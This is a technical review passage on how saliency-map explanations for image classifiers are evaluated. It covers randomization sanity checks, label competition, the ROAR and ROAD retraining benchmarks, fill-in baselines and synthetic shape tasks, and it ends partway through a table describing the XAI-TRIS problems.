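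Hedström and colleagues tested whether their versions are more reliable than the original. A reliable test should give much the same scores and rankings after a tiny disturbance of the input or the weights, and different ones after a severe disturbance. They combined these criteria into a number between 0 and 1 and calculated it for four sets of methods on each of the four combinations of network and dataset. In all 16 cases, one of the new versions had the highest score, Efficient MPRT in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. But many of the differences were small compared with their standard deviations, and no score was above 0.74. A consistent test can still measure the wrong thing, so these results don't resolve the objection about the position of the scores.

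All the methods did poorly in absolute terms under both new versions, and the differences between them were small. All of them changed to some degree when the network changed, so each passes the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. That test therefore does not distinguish Guided Backpropagation from the gradient, although the difference between the two had been the clearest result in 2018.

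### Competition between labels

Changing the map can alter the verdict as easily as changing the score. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, added one step to gradient times input. They compute a map for every label and let the labels compete for each pixel. The predicted label keeps a positive score only if no other label has a higher one, and a negative score only if no other label has a lower one. All other pixels become zero. For a digit that the network classifies as a "3", with only three possible labels, this could look as follows:

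| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "3" | 5 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| Score for "5" | 1 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Score for "7" | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Final map for "3" | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Gupta and Arora's rule keeps a label's score at a pixel only if it is the highest positive or lowest negative score among all the labels. In a randomized network, every label is equally likely to have that score, so with many labels the map is almost blank. Gupta and Arora put the chance that a pixel is kept at $1/k$ for $k$ labels, but because the rule keeps both the highest and the lowest scores, the chance is closer to $2/k$, or 0.2 per cent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

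A trained network's map keeps more of its pixels. If the ReLU network has no biases, this method satisfies completeness, meaning that each label's scores add up to its logit. The predicted label's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so that label should win more pixels than it would by chance. Each label's scores are also concentrated on relatively few pixels. If each label relies on a random fifth of the pixels, two labels compete for only 4 per cent of the image.

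With competition, the bird disappeared from the VGG-19 map when any one layer was randomized, whereas ordinary gradient times input showed the bird whichever layer Gupta and Arora randomized. When they trained a network on MNIST with shuffled labels, the ordinary map still showed the digit, but the map with competition did not. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps. Gupta and Arora presented only example images, without similarity scores, and judged the quality of the trained network's maps by eye.

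The competition method passes because a pixel's brightness multiplies its scores for all labels equally, so which label wins depends on the gradients, and therefore on the weights. Competition removes much of the photograph's influence, which had made the gradient-times-input maps look alike. Those maps already depended on the weights, as their signed correlation shows, but competition makes the dependence visible.

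However, competition discards pixels that matter. If a patch of fur supports "husky" strongly and "malamute" slightly more strongly, it disappears from the map for "husky", even though the husky logit would fall without it. With 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, this could happen often. The map may better explain why the network preferred one label to the others, but it explains the label's own logit less completely. The randomization test cannot show whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. Gupta and Arora suggest looking for subtler checks, since replacing a whole layer or training on shuffled labels disrupts a network drastically.

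## Experiments on what is randomized and on which task

The model randomization test assumes that a faithful map changes when random weights replace the learned ones. Binder and colleagues object that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the trained one, so faithful maps of the two should be fairly similar. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld object to the choice of images. If an image contains a single object in the middle, a trained and an untrained network may both depend on that object, and a faithful method would highlight it for both.

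### Trained features under random layers

Binder and colleagues divide a partly randomized network into two functions,

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, and $g$ for the upper layers, which have random ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g$ receives no information about it and the output cannot depend on it. A faithful map must then give this pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

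Suppose $\phi$ computes two features from an image of four pixels, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_3$, and does not use $x_4$. If the trained upper layers multiply the features by 3 and 1 and add the results, the gradient is $(3, -3, 1, 0)$. With random multipliers of −1 and 2, it is $(-1, 1, 2, 0)$. The fourth pixel's gradient is zero in both cases, and the rank correlation between the two gradients is 0.33 for absolute values but −0.4 for signed values. Binder and colleagues therefore consider the problem worst for tests that discard the signs.

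Binder and colleagues looked for the same effect in VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomized everything above it with five different seeds, and made LRP maps for the true class. Before and after randomization, the maps marked the same features, such as a face, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, and gave low scores to a lake and a lawn. The researchers then left out the upper layers and explained the sum of the activations at layer 12. The lake and the lawn also had low scores in the resulting maps, which suggests that the pattern comes from $\phi$.

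LRP is a questionable choice for this experiment because the rule that Binder and colleagues used in the convolutional layers gives extra weight to positive contributions. Such rules can lose information about the upper layers through rank-one convergence, so the LRP maps might have stayed similar even if a faithful map would have changed. The evidence is also limited to a few example images.

Binder and colleagues also prove that strong features tend to stay influential under random layers. Take a neuron with random weights that receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, each large one being at least $K$ times as big as any small one. If the large activations together raise the neuron's output, the probability that the small ones raise it by more is at most

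$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\Big(K \sqrt{n_L / n_S}\Big)$$

With equal numbers of small and large activations and $K = 5$, this is about 6 per cent. With nine small activations for every large one, it is 17 per cent. So a bird's head that strongly activates the last trained layer will probably influence the output more than the sky does, whatever the random weights are.

The theorem covers only a single neuron. To extend the argument from activations to saliency maps, Binder and colleagues also need a method whose scores grow with an input's contribution. They show that Shapley values (which SHAP estimates), gradient times input, and one variant of LRP have this property. The plain gradient does not, because it measures a rate of change regardless of how large the input is.

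So two faithful maps should be somewhat similar, but nobody has calculated how similar for a real network. Lower layers respond at least slightly to most pixels, so few scores have to be exactly zero. The argument also can't justify identical maps, such as those Guided Backpropagation gives when only the last layer is random. All the features stay the same in this case, but the logit combines them with new weights, so a faithful map should still change.

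### Skip connections

In a residual network (ResNet), each block adds its result to a copy of its input, which bypasses the block on a skip connection. Randomizing the block's weights leaves the copy intact. If the layers above are roughly linear, the output is the sum of a part that depends on the random weights $\theta$ and a part that does not:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

For example, a logit of 12 might be the sum of 2 from the block's weights and 10 from the skip connection. If randomizing those weights changes the 2 to −1, the logit is still 9, and most of a faithful map should also remain unchanged.

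Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and compared all 1,000 logits before and after for three ImageNet pictures. The two sets of logits were clearly correlated. When they randomized a convolution in the last block, the LRP map hardly changed. They then split this map into the relevance that passed through the skip connection and the relevance that passed through the weights. The first part stayed practically the same, while the second changed a lot but was weaker.

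Research on prediction accuracy, without saliency maps, supports them. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, took trained networks and reset the weights of one residual block at a time to their random values from before training. On ImageNet, this raised the average error of a ResNet-152 only from 31.7 to 32.4 per cent, and that of a ResNet-50 from 34.7 to 38.5 per cent. These averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the skip connection itself has weights. In a small fully connected network for MNIST, giving any one layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance.

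How much a layer matters also depends on how the network was trained. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, compared fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same data with different methods. They randomized one layer at a time and measured the cosine distance between the predicted probabilities before and after. For one convolution in the third stage, the distance averaged 36 per cent of the maximum, but it was 95 per cent in a model trained with one kind of image augmentation. Only a few layers mattered in every model, including the first convolution and the final classification layer.

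A single-layer test should therefore report how much the network's outputs changed as well as how much the map changed. If neither changes, the unchanged map is not evidence against the method. Binder and colleagues suggest removing the skip connection's contribution from the map before comparing, but they concede that this would make the test specific to particular architectures.

Skip connections are a much weaker explanation for failures in the top-down cascade, which starts with the final classification layer. No skip connection bypasses that layer, and Zhang and colleagues found that ResNets are not robust to randomizing it. Inception v3, the main network in the 2018 experiments, has no skip connections.

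### Top-down, bottom-up and full randomization

Bottom-up randomization destroys the early features first, so no trained $\phi$ remains below the random layers. Binder and colleagues mentioned this order as a possible improvement, and Hedström and colleagues tried it on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet pictures. Randomizing a single layer in either order reduced accuracy to about 0.1 per cent, the chance level for 1,000 classes. The SSIM between the original and randomized networks' maps fell faster with bottom-up randomization, even for Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule, whose maps had hardly changed with top-down randomization. The differences between methods shrank, but the methods' ranking stayed nearly the same, possibly because noise still affected SSIM.

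Hedström and colleagues prefer the bottom-up order because it disrupts the network more thoroughly. As further evidence, they compared explanations of an intermediate layer's output. Randomizing the first layer changed these explanations. Randomizing the last layer did not, and could not have, because an intermediate layer does not depend on the layers above it.

Bottom-up randomization has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another. If a method only displayed the activations of the first layer, its maps would change at the first step, although they contain nothing about the decision. Top-down randomization would reveal the problem, because the maps would stay the same until the last step. Guided Backpropagation has a milder form of this weakness, and its better result under bottom-up randomization only confirms that it uses the lower layers.

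Another option is to compare the trained network only with a fully random one, which Hedström and colleagues consider simpler. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method whose maps can look like edge images, and uses full randomization to check that they show more than edges. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the maps from before and after randomization had an average Pearson correlation of 0.28, and the regions above a threshold overlapped by only 4 per cent. The change is large, but the test cannot show which layers caused it. A map that depended only on the first few layers might do equally well.

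Part of Binder and colleagues' argument also doesn't apply to fully random networks, because no learned activations survive when every layer is random. *Playing the network backward* reports similarity only for such networks, yet it justifies leaving out SSIM partly on the grounds that activations survive top-down randomization.

Partial randomization is still common. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of VGG-16 and, citing the known shortcomings, treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), cascading randomization on a photograph of a sea lion removed the animal's overall structure from the map before the edges. The paper attributes this to the lower layers, which detect edges and keep their trained weights longest. Binder and colleagues would expect this pattern from a faithful method, but the paper observed it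 on only one image.

### One object in the middle

Some of the similarity between a trained and an untrained network comes from the input image, and changing which layers are randomized cannot remove it. Yona and Greenfeld use the example of an MNIST digit. A trained network has to use the strokes, but a random network's output also depends on them, because the empty background barely activates it. A saliency method that highlights the digit for both networks may therefore be right in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a similar problem, since many of its photographs show one centred object that matches the label.

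Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, measured how well untrained networks pick out objects. They added up all the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, drew a box around the region with above-average values, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped with the true one by at least 50 per cent. They did this for ImageNet and for CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

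| Method | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8% | 19.1% |

The untrained network located objects nearly as well as the trained one. Cao and Wu think this is because backgrounds usually have less texture than objects and so activate fewer ReLUs. In line with this, replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid functions reduced the untrained network's accuracy on the bird photographs to 22.6 per cent. On ImageNet, an untrained VGG-16 was correct in only 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.8 per cent for a box around the whole image. Much of the network's accuracy on ImageNet therefore comes from the objects being large and centred.

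These results support Yona and Greenfeld's premise, but they do not show that every faithful map should stay the same. Adding up the feature maps ignores the class. Cao and Wu also tested CAM, a forerunner of GradCAM that weights the feature maps by the classifier's weights for one class. On ImageNet, its accuracy dropped from 52.9 per cent with a trained network to 33.8 per cent with a random one. An untrained network can therefore respond strongly to an object even when its output for a particular class does not depend on the object as a whole.

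The premise also cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation and the gradient behaved so differently in 2018, because Adebayo and colleagues applied both methods to the same images and networks. Noise in the gradient explains some of the difference, and Guided Backpropagation's insensitivity to the upper layers explains more of it.

### A causal graph that includes the task

Yona and Greenfeld express their objection as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The saliency map $S$ depends on the image $X$ and on the model $M$, which is either trained or random. Both $X$ and $M$ depend on the task $T$, meaning the kind of images and their labels, because the task determines which images the researchers use for the test and what the trained model learns. Yona and Greenfeld therefore call the task a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model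 on the map.

Their remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and then take an average:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random model, and the last factor is the probability that image $x$ belongs to task $t$. If $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero, the choice of model affects the map.

Suppose two tasks are equally common. In the first, the network names a digit. In the second, it says whether a digit is complete, and half the digits have a part missing. A complete digit always appears in the first task and appears half the time in the second, so the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. Suppose a pixel scores 0.8 for the random network, 0.8 for the network that names digits, and 0.1 for the network that looks for missing parts. Then $\Lambda = \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot (-0.7) \approx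 -0.23$. The ordinary test would have found no difference at this pixel.

The randomization test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the path from the task through the image to the map, so "confounding" is not quite the right word here. The formula simply shows that training can have a large effect on the map for one task and a small effect for another. It also lets researchers choose the tasks. Adding a single task on which the maps differ is usually enough to make $\Lambda$ nonzero, so this criterion is very easy to pass.

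*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) provides separate evidence that the result depends on the application. With an Inception network, maps from Integrated Gradients kept the picture's structure after randomization. With BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of short texts, the maps changed almost completely. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers. When the scores are added up over this list, positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's pattern remains. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The rank correlation for images also fell to about zero, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure.

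### Digits, shapes and pairs of objects

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should depend on different pixels from an untrained one. They compared only Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, because these two had performed very differently in the 2018 tests.

In the first task, a network learned to recognize incomplete MNIST digits. Each digit had its lower half deleted with a probability of one half (the figure caption refers to the upper half instead). For complete digits, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation maps looked clearly different from those of an untrained network.

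In the second experiment, each image contained a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, both with 99 per cent accuracy. With either saliency method, the map highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. The maps for a random network looked different from both.

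The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a second group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group, whichever side it was on. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached a test accuracy of about 77 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When an espresso appeared next to a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network. They highlighted both objects for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for one without the fine-tuning.

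Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer the gradient. But they show only example images, without similarity scores or a count of failures. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, warn that comparisons of example images depend on which examples the researchers choose. They instead average maps over many images, sorted from best to worst.

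The correct map is also less certain for the pairs than for the digits. Rao and colleagues placed several pictures in a grid and found that a network's score for one dog could depend on another dog in the grid, because the two shared simple features. A network that is wrong in 23 per cent of cases may well use the wrong object sometimes, and a faithful map should then highlight that object.

More importantly, the experiments compare different networks, while the main complaint about Guided Backpropagation concerns different classes within one network. Yona and Greenfeld designed their tasks so that training would change the early layers, which do affect Guided Backpropagation. A network that never has to identify baboons can learn to suppress their features in its convolutional layers, and the baboon then disappears from the map. In an ordinary ImageNet network, the logits for "espresso"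 and "baboon" share those layers, so the layers must keep both sets of features. A more informative experiment would train one network to identify both objects and then compute a map for each. Selvaraju and colleagues came close to such a test with a photograph of a cat and a dog, and Guided Backpropagation failed it.

Good results on custom tasks also do not guarantee that a method will help users on other tasks. If a network with a sound rule and one with a faulty rule both depend on the same bird, the same map may be faithful to both, but it cannot help a user tell them apart. Yona and Greenfeld's objection therefore counters the claim that the method is unfaithful in such cases, but it does not show that the method is useful for debugging.

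Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug or explain a model with a map that does not depend on it, and Binder and colleagues accept that a change in the weights that alters a network's predictions should also alter the map. In the experiment with added shapes, a Sobel filter would have marked both the digit and the rectangle, whether the network named digits or identified shapes, while Guided Backpropagation, despite its faults, gave different maps for the two networks.

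## Retraining benchmarks with an edge filter as the control

The randomization tests measure whether a map changes when the network does, which gives little evidence of whether it marks the right pixels. Hooker and colleagues tried to measure that directly with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), posted in 2018 and published in 2019. They put two model-free controls, the Sobel filter and a random ranking, through the same procedure as the saliency methods.

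### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and computed a saliency map for every training and test image. They ranked each image's pixels by score and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the mean colour. Then they trained five networks from scratch on the altered training images and averaged their accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy supports the ranking, because the removed pixels must have held information that the new networks could not find elsewhere. The experiments covered ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes).

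Unlike an ordinary occlusion test, ROAR retrains the network on the altered pictures. The original network classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with grey, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. Networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. So the altered pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them.

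They also tried a small artificial problem with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly anyway, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, its accuracy held steady until the 12 useless inputs were gone.

The drawback of retraining is that the map explains the original network, not the new one. Suppose the original network recognizes a bird by its beak and ignores the feet, which would identify the bird equally well. A faithful map marks the beak. The new network, trained on images with the beaks removed, learns to use the feet, and its accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant inputs are gone. But a faithful map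 need not rank the feet next, because the original network ignores them.

### Results against the two controls

The table shows the average accuracy on ImageNet when the new networks see only a tenth of each picture. The first column is ROAR. The second is Keep and Retrain, a reversed version that keeps the highest-scoring tenth, so higher accuracy is better.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
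|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 53.38 |

In the ROAR column, the three basic saliency methods do worse than both controls. Deleting pixels at random makes photographs harder to classify than deleting the pixels that any of these methods marks as most important. VarGrad has the best score by far, except for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients, which is close behind at 11.09.

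The three maps could still depend on the network. The gradient, for example, passes the model randomization test. It may rank pixels badly, or it may rank them well for the original network but still score poorly on ROAR.

In the full results of Hooker and colleagues, a basic method beats random removal in 3 of 45 comparisons, although they write that the basic methods do worse on every dataset and at every level. All three exceptions are for Guided Backpropagation with 10 per cent of the picture removed. On Birdsnap its accuracy is 58.47, against 60.11 for random removal and 59.73 for the Sobel filter (lower is better). Basic methods beat Sobel in nine comparisons, eight of them with Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation beats Sobel in 14 of 15 cases and random removal in 7. The margins over random removal are mostly small, and the basic methods do worse than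 random removal when most of the picture is gone. But people who look at a heatmap mainly notice its brightest parts, so the 10 per cent level arguably matters most to them.

### Why random removal beats the edge filter

The Sobel filter also loses to random removal in 14 of 15 comparisons, which is odd if edges are important to the network. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Take a row of pixels with a step in brightness, and replace the two that an edge filter ranks highest with the mean:

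| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Edge pixels removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The step in brightness is still obvious, because the dark and bright pixels on either side of it remain. Removing a few pixels at random does equally little harm, and at 10 per cent removal the two controls are within about half a point of each other. The gap is largest at 70 per cent, where it reaches 7.4 points on Birdsnap. At that level, random removal has taken pixels out of every detail, while the Sobel ranking has left smooth regions intact, and their borders still show the shape of the object.

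However, scattered removal damages a picture only mildly. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared it with removing a single random rectangle on CUB-200. Both controls choose what to remove without using the network or the picture. With 90 per cent of the area removed, retrained networks reached 61.95 per cent accuracy after scattered removal and 5.33 per cent after rectangle removal.

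Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels all over the image. Some of VarGrad's lead over random pixels must therefore come from removing connected areas. A random rectangle would have been a much tougher control, and without one on ImageNet we can't tell how much of the lead would remain.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of shape by blurring saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also found that the patchiness of each method's masks alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy between methods.

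Blurring may improve a map's ROAR result partly by removing noise, which makes the information in the map easier to use. SmoothGrad rests on the same idea. But noise removal can't explain why an arbitrary rectangle does so well.

### What happens to negative scores

The Keep and Retrain column nearly reverses the ranking. All three basic methods beat both controls, and VarGrad comes last. Hooker and colleagues gave this version less attention because its results are too close together to separate the methods well. Still, a reader who saw only this column would conclude that Guided Backpropagation was the best method and VarGrad was worse than chance.

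Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of the conflict to the sign of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores are removed last, and these are often informative. A bird's wing that looks more like another species' may count against the predicted class, but it is still part of the bird, and a retrained network can learn from it.

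The Birdsnap results of Hooker and colleagues fit this explanation well. For SmoothGrad on gradients, networks retrained on only the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels reached 64.64 per cent accuracy, and those retrained on only the lowest-scoring tenth reached 65.02. A random tenth gave about 38 per cent, and the full pictures 66.65. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels each contained almost all the information the network needed, and ROAR removed only the highest-scoring ones.

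Ranking by magnitude solves this problem. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, the basic methods did slightly better than random removal. In an example by Cai and colleagues, ranking Integrated Gradients by magnitude brought accuracy 6 per cent below that of random removal. The finding that basic saliency maps are no better than chance therefore depends heavily on keeping the signs, much as the randomization results for Integrated Gradients did.

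Whether to take absolute values depends on the task. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found that their method did better on ROAR with absolute values. It did better without them at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a task that needs the signs.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels. Instead of fully retraining the network, they briefly fine-tune its classification layer and freeze the rest, so the network under test stays much closer to the one the map explains. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

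### When the hole reveals the class

The main objection to ROAR is that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class, which gives the retrained network an extra cue. Srinivas and Fleuret noted this problem early on, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyzed its consequences.

Their simplest example is a network that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect map marks the object, and ROAR covers it in grey. The retrained network uses the position of the grey patch to classify every picture correctly, so the perfect map gets the worst possible result.

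In general, let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the picture after the holes have a new colour. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits. Then

$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered picture. If the holes are plain grey, their positions are visible in the picture, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. In the left-or-right example, the terms are 0, 1 and 0, so the full bit of information about the class survives.

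Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which are black-and-white pictures with none of the photographs' content. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs.

The results for Guided Backpropagation on Birdsnap also look like a leak. Accuracy was 55.47 per cent with half the pixels removed and rose to 59.76 per cent with 90 per cent removed. The pixels left at 90 per cent are a subset of those left at 50 per cent, so their values can't contain more information. The extra information probably came from the shape of the remaining area. Easier training could also have contributed, but random variation between runs was far too small to explain the rise.

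Masking the pixels that an edge filter ranks highest should reveal a lot about the class. These pixels run along the object's outline, so filling them with grey in a photograph of a bird produces something like a line drawing of the bird. A retrained network can learn to recognize the class from this drawing. The Sobel filter would then do badly in ROAR even if the original network relied entirely on edges, because the grey pixels still show where the edges were. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, which gives random removal an advantage over every ranking that depends on the image's content.

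A tie between a saliency method and the Sobel filter is hard to interpret. The map may contain nothing beyond edges, or it may be a good map whose mask leaks about as much information about the class as an outline does. A saliency map can also leak in a way that an edge filter can't, because researchers often compute the map for the class that the original network predicts, as Song and colleagues did, and the mask may then carry information about that prediction. A map that depends strongly on the network's decision could lose to Sobel for that reason. Training a network on Sobel masks alone would show how much of the control's result comes from the outline, but Rong and colleagues did not include an edge filter among their eight methods.

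### Filling the holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the missing pixels hard to spot by replacing each with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where adjacent pixels are missing, their values depend on one another, so the program solves for them together. It also adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the filled-in values. The averaging works because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated (on CIFAR-10, 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones).

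When Rong and colleagues filled the removed pixels with grey, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of the eight methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping retraining cut the time for one method from over an hour to about half a minute.

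The new filling also changed the rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad came last among the four variants of Integrated Gradients when the most important pixels were removed first and filled with grey. With the new filling, it came first in both removal orders, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, came third and fourth. These results are for tiny CIFAR-10 images, although Rong and colleagues report that larger images from Food 101 support their findings.

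Better agreement between two removal orders doesn't prove that either is right. Blurring the maps still improved ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, so the bias towards connected regions remains. Cai and colleagues object that many saliency methods measure importance relative to a particular baseline input, and that filling the holes with something else measures something different. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain*, a 2024 proposal for another variant, adds that interpolating from neighbours makes sense only for images.

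The edge filter probably scores poorly under ROAD too. In the row of eight pixels above, interpolation would replace the two missing values with 3 and 6, giving 0, 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 9, 9. This removes the grey line but restores the edge as a short ramp. If a map marks thin lines, deleting the pixels it marks will seem to remove little information.

### How the fill-in value changes the ranking

Most researchers don't retrain the network. They use an occlusion test, often called the deletion score, or its reverse, the insertion score, which starts from an empty picture and puts the highest-ranked pixels back. Both require choosing what replaces the missing pixels, and that choice had already changed the rankings in the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000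 ImageNet pictures, using 11 ways to fill in the missing pixels. The ranking of the saliency methods changed considerably depending on how the pixels were filled in.

In a linear model, too, the choice of filling in effect determines which saliency method scores best. Suppose two pixels have brightness 1 and 5 and weights 2 and 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 2 and 5 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, filling with zeros makes gradient times input and Integrated Gradients optimal, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

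Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a poor reason, since about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike anything in the training data. The score therefore mostly reflects how the network handles strange inputs. Picard and colleagues also found that, among the usual fillings, those that removed more information made the pictures stranger.

Realistic filling can put back the information that was removed. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the missing background convincingly will fill it with snow. Picard and colleagues instead fill with an image they search for, one that brings the activations of the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This is a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data, but that alone doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct.

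*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) stops treating deletion tests on medical images as a meaningful measure of quality, because the results varied with what replaced the deleted pixels and no criterion identified a reliable replacement. A less drastic option is to train the network on images with missing parts. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this and evaluates all saliency methods on the same network.

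Practice has changed little. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still fill pixels with zeros for deletion and with a blurred image for insertion, and they train a network to produce maps that score well on this kind of test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a steep drop in ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10 as proof that its maps find the essential pixels. Given the results for random rectangles, a steep drop is weak evidence unless a control with equally connected masks produces a smaller one.

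Some papers still use edge-like controls, but not always for the faithfulness score, where they are needed. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compares saliency maps of mammograms with a filter that marks small bright spots and with maps from randomized networks, but only to judge whether the maps locate tumours. To measure faithfulness, it replaces pixels using ROAD filling. It takes the drop in the classifier's score when the most important pixels go first and subtracts the drop when the least important go first. An uninformative map would score zero, and the difference was above zero in 94 to 99 per cent of images. An edge filter might well score above zero too, because it ranks smooth tissue last.

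## Image tasks with a known answer

Retraining and occlusion tests check whether pixels matter by removing them, but the removal distorts the results. Some researchers avoid this by making the images themselves. They decide which pixels contain information about the label, train a network, and measure how much of each saliency map falls on those pixels. They can score an edge filter in the same way, which shows how well the informative pixels can be found from the image alone. Yona and Greenfeld used a similar idea in their tasks with digits and shapes, but they judged the maps by eye.

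### Shapes on a noisy background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built images of 64 by 64 pixels from tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. A network has to sort the images into two classes, and there are four versions of the problem:

| Problem | What separates the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right, added to the background |
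| Multiplicative | The same shapes and positions, but the shape rescales the background instead of adding to it |
| Rigid | A T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, each lighter or darker than the background; the class depends on whether they match |

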